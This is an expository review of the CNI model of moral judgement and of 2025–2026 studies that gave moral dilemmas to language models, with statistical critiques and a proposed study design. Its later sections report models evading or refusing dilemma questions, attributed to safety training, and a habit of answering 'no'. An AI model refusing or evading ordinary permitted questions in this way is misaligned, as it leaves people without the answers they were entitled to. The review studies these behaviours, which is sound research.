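When both norms and consequences opposed a forbidden action, participants given the revised stories endorsed it about half as often as those in two earlier CNI studies, a drop of about 17 percentage points. The revised stories may not explain the whole drop, because participants also no longer saw four similar versions of the same story in one session, which made it harder to confuse one version with another.

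When consequences and norms both favoured acting, participants gave contrary answers as often as before. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer traced most of these answers to a minority who seemed to have confused action with inaction, perhaps by saying whether the killing was acceptable when the question was about preventing it. These participants had lower C and N parameters and a higher I parameter. If participants in earlier studies made similar mistakes, part of the reported preference for inaction came from misreading the question. The researchers inferred this confusion from patterns of answers, and a comprehension check after each dilemma would test for it more directly.

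Mistakenly reversed answers cannot explain why N was higher in dilemmas where the norm required action. People who reverse their answers in those dilemmas appear to violate the norm, which lowers N, so the true gap may be larger than the estimate.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had already recommended in their earlier paper that future CNI studies include a skip option. Researchers cannot apply either of their models to older data collected without one, so the CNI model and the simpler scoring methods remain useful for those studies. The methods compare as follows:

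| Method | Answers needed | Estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNI model | Action or inaction in four types of dilemma | C, N, I | C and N are the same in every type; consequences come first |
| proCNI model | Acceptance or rejection of a forbidden harm, with different benefits and defaults | C, N, inertia | C, N and inertia are the same in every type |
| CAN algorithm | Same as the CNI model | C, N, overall action A | C and N are the same in every type |
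| Item response tree | Same as the CNI model | Three scores per person, three locations per dilemma | One curve links scores to answers; C or N comes first |
| CNIS model | Action, inaction or skip in four types of dilemma | Four C, two N, I, S | People skip only when neither consequences nor norms decide; I and S are the same in every type |
| CNIS Conflict model | Same as the CNIS model, for means and side effects | Separate C and N values, I, S, Con, Res | Only incongruent dilemmas cause conflict; I, S, Con and Res do not vary between the types they apply to |

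## Language models given the CNI dilemmas in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers began giving the CNI dilemmas to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, so a model's "no" to the footbridge dilemma may reflect the norm against killing or a tendency to say no to almost any drastic proposal. As in studies of people, the rate at which a model accepts sacrifices cannot distinguish these explanations, but its answers to all four types of dilemma can help.

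At least three studies had given CNI dilemmas to language models by early 2026, but only one estimated C, N and I. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a description of current AI. In this section, a model "accepts" an action if it answers yes or gives a high rating, regardless of how it reached that answer.

### Parameter values for three models

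Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, gave the set of 48 dilemmas to Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, three models that anyone can download. They did not state which size of DeepSeek-R1 they used, and DeepSeek released versions ranging from a very large model to ones small enough for a laptop.

Each dilemma asked whether the action was acceptable. The prompt told the model that it was in a moral dilemma and asked for a yes or no and a certainty rating from 1 to 7, without an explanation. To vary social exposure, the prompt also said either that two people could observe the decision or that nobody could. Wu and Deng ran every dilemma ten times in each condition, which gave 480 answers per model per condition.

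| Model | Condition | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Unobserved | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Observed | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | Unobserved | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| | Observed | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unobserved | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
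| | Observed | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

N is higher than C in every row. The two parameters are shares of different totals, but N is still higher when both are converted to shares of all answers. For the unobserved Llama3-8B, about 58 per cent of answers followed the norm and 5 per cent followed the consequences.

Neither consequences nor norms explain most of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without observers, five answers in eight belong to the "action regardless" branch. In seven of the twelve stories, the model accepted forbidden actions whose benefits were too small to justify the harm (p2). Wu and Deng tested no people, but Ng and colleagues had used the same 48 dilemmas with people. In their third experiment, the parameters for participants who trusted their intuition imply a p2 of only 13 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's low I could reflect a general tendency to approve of action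 or just a tendency to answer yes, since yes always meant accepting the action.

The models' C values are also low compared with those of the human groups in Ng and colleagues' experiments, which were between 0.19 and 0.32. Without observers, Qwen accepted required actions in five stories when the benefits were greater than the costs and in seven when they were smaller. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were nine and eleven. In these dilemmas, consequences had the opposite of the intended effect. A C of 0 hides this reversal because C is a probability and cannot be negative.

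Qwen's I of 1 may come from following only the norms that forbid action, rather than from an absolute preference for inaction. A model that followed every norm forbidding an action, ignored every norm requiring one, and otherwise chose action and inaction equally often would accept no forbidden actions and half of the required ones. The standard analysis would give it an N of 0.50 and an I of 1, the same values as the unobserved Qwen. A habit of answering no could also contribute. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports this habit in most of the models tested. The published table also appears to swap the confidence intervals for Qwen's N and I.

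### Ten runs, but nearly always the same answer

Wu and Deng set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. At that setting a model should give almost the same answer every time, and these models seem to have done so. Of the 24 rates of action in the table, 23 match a multiple of one twelfth after rounding, as expected if a model answered each of the twelve stories the same way in all ten runs.

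Ten identical answers to the same story show that the answer is repeatable, but they are no more informative than one answer about how the model responds to other stories. The published confidence intervals are calculated as if all 480 answers were separate observations. If there are effectively only 48, the intervals should be about three times as wide.

The wider interval changes one of Wu and Deng's main conclusions, that norms significantly influenced all three models. DeepSeek-R1's N of 0.21 has a published interval from 0.13 to 0.29, but the wider interval would include 0, so the influence of norms on that model would no longer be significant. The conclusion still holds for Qwen and Llama3-8B, whose N values are much higher. DeepSeek-R1's stronger tendency towards action also holds, because its I would remain clearly below 0.5.

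The number of observations also affects whether the CNI model appears to fit. The CNI model requires p1 − p2 to equal p3 − p4, but for the unobserved DeepSeek-R1 these differences are 0.08 and −0.17. G² would be about 14 with 480 separate answers, which indicates severe misfit, but only about 1.4 with 48, which is no cause for concern. Wu and Deng did not report a test of fit.

Qwen's N fell from 0.50 to 0.33 when the prompt mentioned observers, and Wu and Deng concluded that observation made its answers less consistent with moral norms. But a change in only four of its 48 answers could produce this drop. DeepSeek-R1's I fell from 0.21 to 0.11, which could also come from four changed answers. Adding any sentence to the prompt might change a few answers, so the experiment needed a control condition with an irrelevant sentence.

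Wu and Deng also gave two copies of a model a joint task. In the parallel condition, each copy decided separately and both learned the results afterwards. In the collaborative condition, they had to keep deciding until their answers matched.

| Model | Condition | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Parallel | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
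| | Collaborative | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Llama3-8B | Parallel | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| | Collaborative | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Parallel | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| | Collaborative | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Collaboration significantly lowered Qwen's N and I in Wu and Deng's analysis, but changed answers to three dilemmas would explain both results. No parameter changed significantly in the other two models. DeepSeek-R1 accepted fewer required actions when collaborating, which Wu and Deng describe as a moderation of its tendency to act. But its I parameter hardly changed, so the claim depends on the raw rates, not the CNI analysis.

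"Collaborative" also overstates what the procedure involved, since the prompt did not ask the copies to exchange arguments. Two copies of the same model at temperature zero, given the same prompt, should usually agree at once. Most of the difference between the conditions may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

### Models that discuss the dilemma

Keshmirian and colleagues had models exchange arguments in their 2025 study. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen2.5-32B and two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ, which write out their working at length before they answer.

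In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument about a person's decision and rated the decision's moral acceptability from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the decision for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. Each trial was run three times, with a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and default settings for the other models, so repeated runs could differ more than Wu and Deng's.

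The main experiment used traditional dilemmas. In personal cases like the footbridge dilemma, groups gave higher ratings to harming one person for the sake of several. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 80 per cent higher for groups than for a model working alone. All six models showed the effect, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

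One discussion printed in the appendix shows how ratings can rise. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. The two copies first rated the decision to choose a child at 2 and 3. Each praised the other's points, largely repeated them and raised its rating, until both had reached 6. In private, one went up to 7. The number of children at stake was clear from the start, so it's hard to explain the higher ratings as a discovery about consequences. The copies' agreement with each other seems at least as good an explanation, although a single discussion can't settle this.

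### What ratings can and cannot say about C, N and I

Keshmirian and colleagues used the CNI dilemmas to look for the source of the change, as Rokosz and colleagues had done with human groups. But Rokosz and colleagues estimated the three parameters, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues only compared the models' ratings within each type of dilemma. The CNI equations show what each possible source should do to the rate of accepting action:

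| Type of dilemma | Higher C | Higher N | Lower I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater (p1) | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Forbidden, benefits smaller (p2) | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Required, benefits greater (p3) | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Required, benefits smaller (p4) | Falls | Rises | Rises |

Across the six models, ratings rose significantly only for required actions with benefits greater than costs. Keshmirian and colleagues took this to mean that discussion had increased C without changing N or I. That does not follow, because this is the one type of dilemma in which a higher C, a higher N and a lower I would all raise ratings.

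Suppose that Anna's p3 rose from 0.79 to 0.87 and nothing else changed. With the CAN algorithm, her C score would rise from 0.30 to 0.34 and her N score from 0.35 to 0.39, so the change would be equally good evidence of greater sensitivity to consequences and of greater sensitivity to norms. A higher rating in these dilemmas is also not distinctively utilitarian, because the norm requires the action too.

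The claims about individual models have similar problems. GPT-4.1's groups gave higher ratings only to forbidden actions with greater benefits, and Keshmirian and colleagues describe this model as making exceptions to rules when the gain is large. This fits the ratings, but a higher C, a lower N or a lower I could each have contributed to them. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.049), and ratings for the other types may also have changed without the change reaching significance.

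The results for Llama3.3 are harder to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues report that its groups became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, and they identify these as the dilemmas in which a required action has greater benefits. By their own definition, the action in those dilemmas has the best outcome. The signs of the coefficients do not resolve the contradiction, because they describe some positive and some negative values as increases in utilitarian judgement. If Llama3.3's groups did give higher ratings to harmful and beneficial actions alike, a lower I would explain this better than the concern with outcomes that Keshmirian and colleagues propose.

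The paper also contradicts itself on impartial beneficence, the belief in equal concern for everyone's welfare. Its text reports that discussion significantly increased agreement with this belief across all models. The accompanying table gives these changes from working alone to working in a group:

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Acceptance of instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | −0.27 | 3.35* |
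| GPT-4.1 | −1.15* | 1.67* |
| Llama3.3 | −5.36* | 1.63* |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43* |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77* | 2.61* |

An asterisk marks a significant change. If the table is right, three models became significantly less committed to impartial beneficence and none became significantly more so. The signs in that column may be reversed, but reversing them across the whole table would make most groups less accepting of harm, which would contradict the study's main finding. Until someone resolves the conflict between the table and the abstract, the abstract's suggestion that discussion makes some models more impartial has little support. The abstract also contrasts the models with human groups, although according to the CNI analysis the models' combined pattern resembles that of human groups.

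These problems affect the explanation but not the main result, which is that models rated direct harm for the greater good as more acceptable after discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues could learn much more from the data they already have by counting ratings above 4 as acceptance and fitting the CNI model, or by putting the average ratings into the CAN formulas, which need only differences between averages.

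### ChatGPT, Claude and one hospital story

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, Barabadi and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with Iranians who had answered in Persian, their first language, or in a second language. Only one of the study's twelve scenarios has the four CNI versions. In that scenario, the participant plays a hospital director whose son is severely ill with COVID-19. The human answers come from a 2023 study by Barabadi, Rahmani Tabar and Booth, in which 494 people read the story in Persian or English.

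| Version | People | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the son off his ventilator to save five patients' lives? | 55.5% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take him off it to spare five patients painful lung inflammation? | Most said no | No | No |
| Move him to a better hospital to save his life, if nurses may catch a non-fatal infection? | Most said yes | Yes | No |
| Move him, if infected nurses may die? | 47% yes | No | No |

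The 2023 study used the CNI model to analyse the human answers. The 2026 study instead compared the language models' choices directly with the human percentages. Fitting the CNI model to one story would have added little. ChatGPT's four answers all follow the consequences, so C would be 1, and N and I could not be estimated.

Claude Sonnet's answers do not fit the equations. They changed with the consequences when the norm forbade the action, but not when the norm required it. The CAN algorithm would give it an N score of −0.50, because it accepted a forbidden action but no required ones. Barabadi and colleagues report that its refusal to move the son mentioned public health. It may have treated even a non-fatal infection of nurses as a serious harm, in which case that version of the dilemma did not present the intended balance of consequences. A single unexpected answer cannot show whether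 this would happen in other stories.

Barabadi and colleagues asked the models the original questions through the models' ordinary websites, with the default settings. If a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, they asked it again to choose an option. Their tables give only one choice per model for each question. A single yes matches the human majority in the first version, but it cannot show whether the model would answer yes 55 per cent of the time or always.

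Barabadi and colleagues did not report the models' Persian and English answers separately, so the comparison cannot show whether the language of the question affects a model as it affects people. In the 2023 data, people who read the story in Persian focused more on outcomes than those who read it in English, the reverse of the usual foreign-language effect.

Elsewhere, both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, while more than a third of the people who answered in Persian or English would have pushed him. When throwing a switch was also an option, both models chose it. Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models are not uniformly utilitarian, and the contrast between the footbridge and ventilator answers is enough to support this.

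The paper also reports that ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 made the same choice 82.4 per cent of the time, and that Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so 70.6 per cent of the time. It presents these figures as a check on the order of the answer options, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the new version and how much from the new order. Either way, researchers cannot assume that results for one version will apply to its successor.

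### Comparing the three studies

No model appears in more than one of the studies, and the studies also differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Wu and Deng | Keshmirian and colleagues | Barabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNI material | 12 stories, 48 dilemmas | All four types of dilemma | 1 story, 4 dilemmas |
| Answer | Yes or no, with certainty | Rating from 1 to 7 | Yes or no |
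| Runs | 10 | 3 | 1 reported |
| C, N and I estimated for models | Yes | No | No |
| Human comparison | None | Findings from earlier group studies | Answers from an earlier study |

Wu and Deng examined joint decisions, as did Keshmirian and colleagues, and their results conflict less than they seem to. The traditional dilemmas in which Keshmirian and colleagues found that discussion raised acceptance of harm correspond to forbidden actions with greater benefits (p1). In Wu and Deng's collaborative condition, p1 stayed the same for Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 and rose by the equivalent of one story for Llama3-8B. The results most likely differ because Wu and Deng's models had no real discussion, though the models and dilemmas differed too.

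The evidence about consequences is more puzzling. Wu and Deng's models had C values near 0, whereas ChatGPT's answers to the hospital story followed the consequences every time. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also changed the consequences of a scenario and measured how far preferences shifted, though it did not use CNI dilemmas. The preferences of larger commercial models often shifted more than people's did. In a case about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm, people's preferences shifted moderately, while those of some models reversed completely. The shifts of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small older model, had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04).

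Wu and Deng's low C values may therefore be typical only of small or older models. The existing studies cannot confirm this because they differ in their stories, prompts and scoring as well as their models. Running Wu and Deng's 48 dilemmas on a small and a large model from the same family, with the same prompt, would test this directly.

The models in Wu and Deng's study differed widely, even though they were given the same stories and prompts. When a single copy of a model answered and both the norm and the consequences opposed an action, Qwen never accepted the action, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted it more than half the time. An average C, N or I across language models would therefore not describe either of them.

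## Conditions for comparing people and language models

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi and colleagues gave language models the same questions that people had answered, with the same wording and options. This makes the comparison fair only if the wording affects people and models in the same way. If a question makes a model more likely to say no but has no such effect on people, it will produce a difference unrelated to consequences, norms or a reluctance to act.

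Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group. It is separate from the CNI model's own assumption that C and N are constant across the four types of dilemma. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires measurement invariance for any comparison of average scores between people and models.

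### A habit of answering no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* provides the clearest evidence that wording affects people and language models differently. Cheung, Maier and Lieder first compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The questions comprised 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. On its own, this omission bias would appear as a high I in the CNI model.

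A second study, with 474 people, found that a bias towards answering no was another reason for the same answers. When the researchers reworded the questions so that yes and no swapped meanings, most models still leaned towards no, so their advice flipped. People did not show this bias. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder named GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Both biases therefore probably come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, but the study compared only one family of models, so this may not be true of the others.

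In CNI dilemmas, "no" usually means inaction. The second row below shows the results for a hypothetical model whose answers match Anna's, except that it answers "no" on 20 per cent of trials whatever the question. In the third row, the question is reversed so that "no" means action.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
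| Forced "no", ordinary question | 0.352 | 0.112 | 0.632 | 0.392 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Forced "no", reversed question | 0.552 | 0.312 | 0.832 | 0.592 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Average of both questions | 0.452 | 0.212 | 0.732 | 0.492 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

With the ordinary question, the language model seems less sensitive than Anna to both consequences and norms, and much more averse to action. The test of fit does not detect a problem, because p1 − p2 and p3 − p4 are both 0.24.

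### Reversing the question

Asking the question both ways separates the two biases. A preference for inaction keeps I above 0.5 in both versions, while a habit of answering "no" raises I in the ordinary version and lowers it in the reversed one. In this example, the reversed question raises every rate of action by 0.20, which is how often the model gives a forced "no". Dividing the ordinary rates by 0.80 then gives Anna's rates. Averaging the two versions brings I close to its true value but leaves C and N too low.

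"Would you withhold the drug?" reverses "Would you give her the drug?" For judgements of acceptability, the reversed question should be "Is it unacceptable to give her the drug?", because someone may find both giving and withholding the drug acceptable.

Changing the situation instead of the wording does not solve the problem. Lee, Song and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios in *OMIT the Action* (2026). In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first version asks whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Lee and colleagues count a "no" to both as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and within each family the larger model had the lower rate.

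However, a model that habitually answers no would also answer no to both questions. The rates therefore mix the two biases that Cheung and colleagues separated, and telling them apart would require reversed versions of both questions. The rates are also unusually high because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which simulated advocates of five moral theories disagreed. The rate averaged about 30 per cent across the models in these scenarios and 12 per cent in a sample of the rejected ones.

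### Words, positions and labels

The correction in the worked example assumes that the forced "no" is equally common in every dilemma, which is unlikely. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The form of the question affected a model's answers most when the model was nearly undecided and hardly at all when it clearly favoured one side. In a CNI study, the bias would probably be strongest in incongruent dilemmas, so dividing every rate by the same number would not remove it.

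Huang also points out that a model may answer "no" because it favours the word, its position on the page or the verdict it expresses. He measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position as the second option. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on the same test. But when Huang labelled the options A and B instead of yes and no, it favoured whichever option affirmed the question, with a bias of 0.42, even after he had balanced the labels and their order. Reversing a yes-or-no question would not have revealed this bias.

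Labels alone can greatly change a model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the apparent preferences of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent, but it gave the same answer across all 16 prompt formats in only 12.6 per cent of dilemmas.

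Oh and Demberg traced some of the preferences reported for language models in an earlier study to its unbalanced design. Case 1 was the option that saved more people three times as often as Case 2 was, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have appeared to favour saving more people. The CNI questions have a similar imbalance, because answering "yes" nearly always means endorsing action.

Researchers can also avoid fixed answer options. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, and models from two developers then classified the statements. The two classifications agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. They also correlated with the first models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. Averaging over opposite wordings did equally well. So researchers who balance their questions can get a usable measure of a model's leanings, even if they cannot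 tell which kind of bias they have cancelled out.

### Answers that are too consistent

A model may also follow a rule so strictly that the CNI equations no longer work. The table shows four simple rules and their scores from the CAN algorithm.

| Rule | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | CNI model | CAN scores (C, N, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the consequences | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C = 1, N and I undefined | 1, 0, 0.50 |
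| Follow the norm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C = 0, N = 1, I undefined | 0, 1, 0.50 |
| Act only if both favour acting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Does not fit | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Act unless both oppose acting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Does not fit | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 |

Some programs will still print values for the undefined parameters, but these values mean nothing.

The third rule is more misleading. It breaks the CNI model's constraint, since p1 − p2 is 0 and p3 − p4 is 1, but maximum-likelihood estimation still gives a C of 0.33, an N of 0.50 and an I of 1. These values look reasonable for a cautious respondent, but they predict rates of 0.33, 0, 0.67 and 0.33, and three of the four are off by 0.33. With twelve stories of each type, G² would be about 29, so a test of fit would reveal the problem if the researchers ran one.

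The CAN scores describe the third rule better, since they show equal responses to consequences and norms and a low overall rate of action. The raw rates are clearer still. They show that the language model chooses inaction whenever consequences and norms conflict. The I parameter does not capture this caution because the language model gives no contrary answers.

### One model is not a sample of people

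A group's average may not describe any of its members. A group of 100 people could produce Anna's rates if 30 of them always followed consequences, 35 always followed norms, 21 never acted and 14 always acted. A model that always followed consequences would be far from the group's average C of 0.30, but it would give the same answers as 30 people in the group. Researchers should therefore compare a model with the spread of individual people as well as with their average.

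The spread across repeated runs of a model is not comparable to the spread across people. The runs share the same training and internal parameters, so they are not equivalent to answers from different people (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o-mini rated the morality of cutting off an elder's beard to shame him. The standard deviation was 1.80 among people and 0.04 among runs of the model. A thousand runs would measure the model's rating of this act very precisely, but they would not show how a thousand people differ.

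Huang collected 1.35 million answers but treated the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so each comparison had at most 18 independent units. The dilemma is also the right unit for CNI studies, as Wu and Deng's repeated runs illustrated.

Runs from one day also do not reliably represent the model on another. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the switch dilemma. It answered yes in 30 per cent of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026, but in only 14 per cent of 100 runs nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. The margin of error for the first figure is about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the drop. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model.

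### Stories the models may have read

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* avoids trolley and lifeboat problems because they probably appear in models' training data. The CNI stories are less famous, but researchers have published and discussed them for years. A model may therefore repeat a familiar answer without responding to the details of the version it is given.

This matters especially for the CNI design, because the four versions of each dilemma differ in only a few crucial details. Schröder and colleagues tested the effect of such small changes by rewording 30 published descriptions of moral and immoral acts. When they changed "shame him" to "shave him" in the beard example, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. If a model's answers likewise barely change when a deadly virus is replaced with one that causes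 stomach cramps, its C score will be low. That score would correctly describe the model's answers to the published stories but might not predict its answers to new ones.

One check is to tell the same story in a different setting. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) turns the trolley problem into an airplane crash. On the question of what to do, Zephyr, a small model, scored 63.2 for the trolley and 84.3 for the airplane. Familiarity with the trolley could explain the difference, but so could general inconsistency, since more than half of Zephyr's answers were unusable.

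Disguising a published story is difficult. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite dilemmas from a Reddit forum, then asked it three times whether each one came from the forum. Only 7.2 per cent went unrecognised all three times. Writing new stories is safer, but a new CNI story may fail to set up the intended norm, as the abduction dilemma did. Researchers have to test new stories on people before they can learn anything from a model's answers.

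### Refusals

People in a CNI study nearly always choose an answer, whereas language models' responses sometimes don't contain one. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked OpenAI's o1-mini 1,000 times whether to push the man off the footbridge. The responses were yes 40.1 per cent of the time and no 19.4 per cent, and the rest were evasions or refusals. The share of yes answers is 67 per cent if researchers exclude the evasions and refusals, but 40 per cent if they count them as inaction.

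Refusals can also hide a consistent answer. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?", 69 per cent of its responses were evasions or refusals and 14 per cent were yes. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99 per cent were yes. He attributes the refusals to safety training, which can lead the model to refuse requests for advice.

In a CNI study, a safety filter could look like respect for norms. Suppose a filter blocks half of a model's answers about forbidden actions but none about required ones, and researchers score the blocked answers as "no". Anna's p1 and p2 would fall from 0.44 and 0.14 to 0.22 and 0.07, while p3 and p4 would stay the same. Liu and Liao's averaging formula would give a C of about 0.23 and an N of about 0.64, compared with her true values of 0.30 and 0.50. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately for each type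 of dilemma. Pressing a model until it chooses, as Barabadi and colleagues did, yields a complete set of answers but hides which dilemmas it initially did not answer.

### Matching judgements and decisions

The wording of the question matters too, since people have a lower N and a higher I for decisions than for judgements. If researchers compared a model's judgements with people's decisions, even a model that responded exactly as people do would seem more sensitive to norms and less averse to action.

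The gap between answers to different questions about the same dilemma can be far larger for models than for people. GPT-4o-mini almost never said yes when Himmelreich asked "Should I push?" in the footbridge dilemma, but it said that pushing was morally permissible 92 per cent of the time. A tendency to say yes may explain part of this gap, since the model said yes in the switch dilemma even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no.

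Researchers also need to distinguish a model's own answer from its prediction of what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes six models' answers to 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the crime ranged from minor to critical. The models answered three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

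Every model nearly always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90 per cent. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. The models' own decisions were closer to their moral judgements than to their predictions about people. A prompt that tells a model to answer like a typical participant may therefore elicit a prediction, and researchers should not present the result as the model's own judgement or decision.

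### The objection that verdicts reveal little

Even a perfectly matched comparison between people and language models would cover only their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one tested the models' verdicts. Nearly all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Real situations seldom come with these facts picked out, and an adviser that cannot notice them will fail even if it answers prepared dilemmas sensibly.

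*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises a related distinction that Haas and colleagues draw between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, which they call the facsimile problem. According to an account from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, people need to know whether a model is only imitating moral reasoning before they rely on it to decide, for example, who receives an organ transplant.

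The CNI model can be defended on the grounds that it is meant only to describe verdicts, so the facsimile problem does not make its parameters wrong. It also does not need a correct answer to each dilemma, a requirement that Snoswell and colleagues criticise. Answers to four versions of a story also provide more information than a single verdict can.

This reply successfully defends the measurement, but it also limits what we can conclude from the results. A model with the same C, N and I as the average person may still lack human-like moral understanding, and a model with a higher C is not necessarily a better adviser. Testing moral competence requires other methods. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), for example, scores how well models identify and weigh the relevant features of a case, connect them with reasons and recognise what further information they need.

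### A design for a sound comparison

A study that meets these conditions could use 24 stories, 12 published and 12 new, with four versions of each, for 96 dilemmas. Researchers would first test the new stories on a separate group of people and discard any in which changing the norm or the consequences did not shift the rate of action in the intended direction.

Eight hundred people would each answer 24 dilemmas, with one version of every story and six dilemmas of each type. Each quarter of the group would answer a different question: whether the action was acceptable, whether it was unacceptable, whether they would do it, or whether they would decline to do it. Each dilemma would therefore get 50 answers to each question. Both people and models could skip a dilemma, and researchers would count a model's skips separately from its refusals.

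Each model would answer all 96 dilemmas in all four forms, with each question in a new conversation. Each question would be run ten times with each order of the answer options, giving 7,680 answers per model. The researchers would repeat the procedure a month later and add a smaller set of free-text answers as a check. They would record the exact version, date and settings, and how much reasoning the model actually produced. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of calls.

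The analysis would start with the four rates of action for each form of the question. If the CNI model fitted, the researchers would estimate its parameters with C first and again with N first. If it did not fit, or if the answers were too consistent, they would report the raw rates and CAN scores. To calculate confidence intervals, they would repeatedly draw new samples of stories and people from their data, without treating a model's runs as extra participants. Before collecting any answers, they would also publish how they planned to interpret the possible results:

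| Difference between the model and people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's I is higher with ordinary questions and lower with reversed ones | A habit of answering no |
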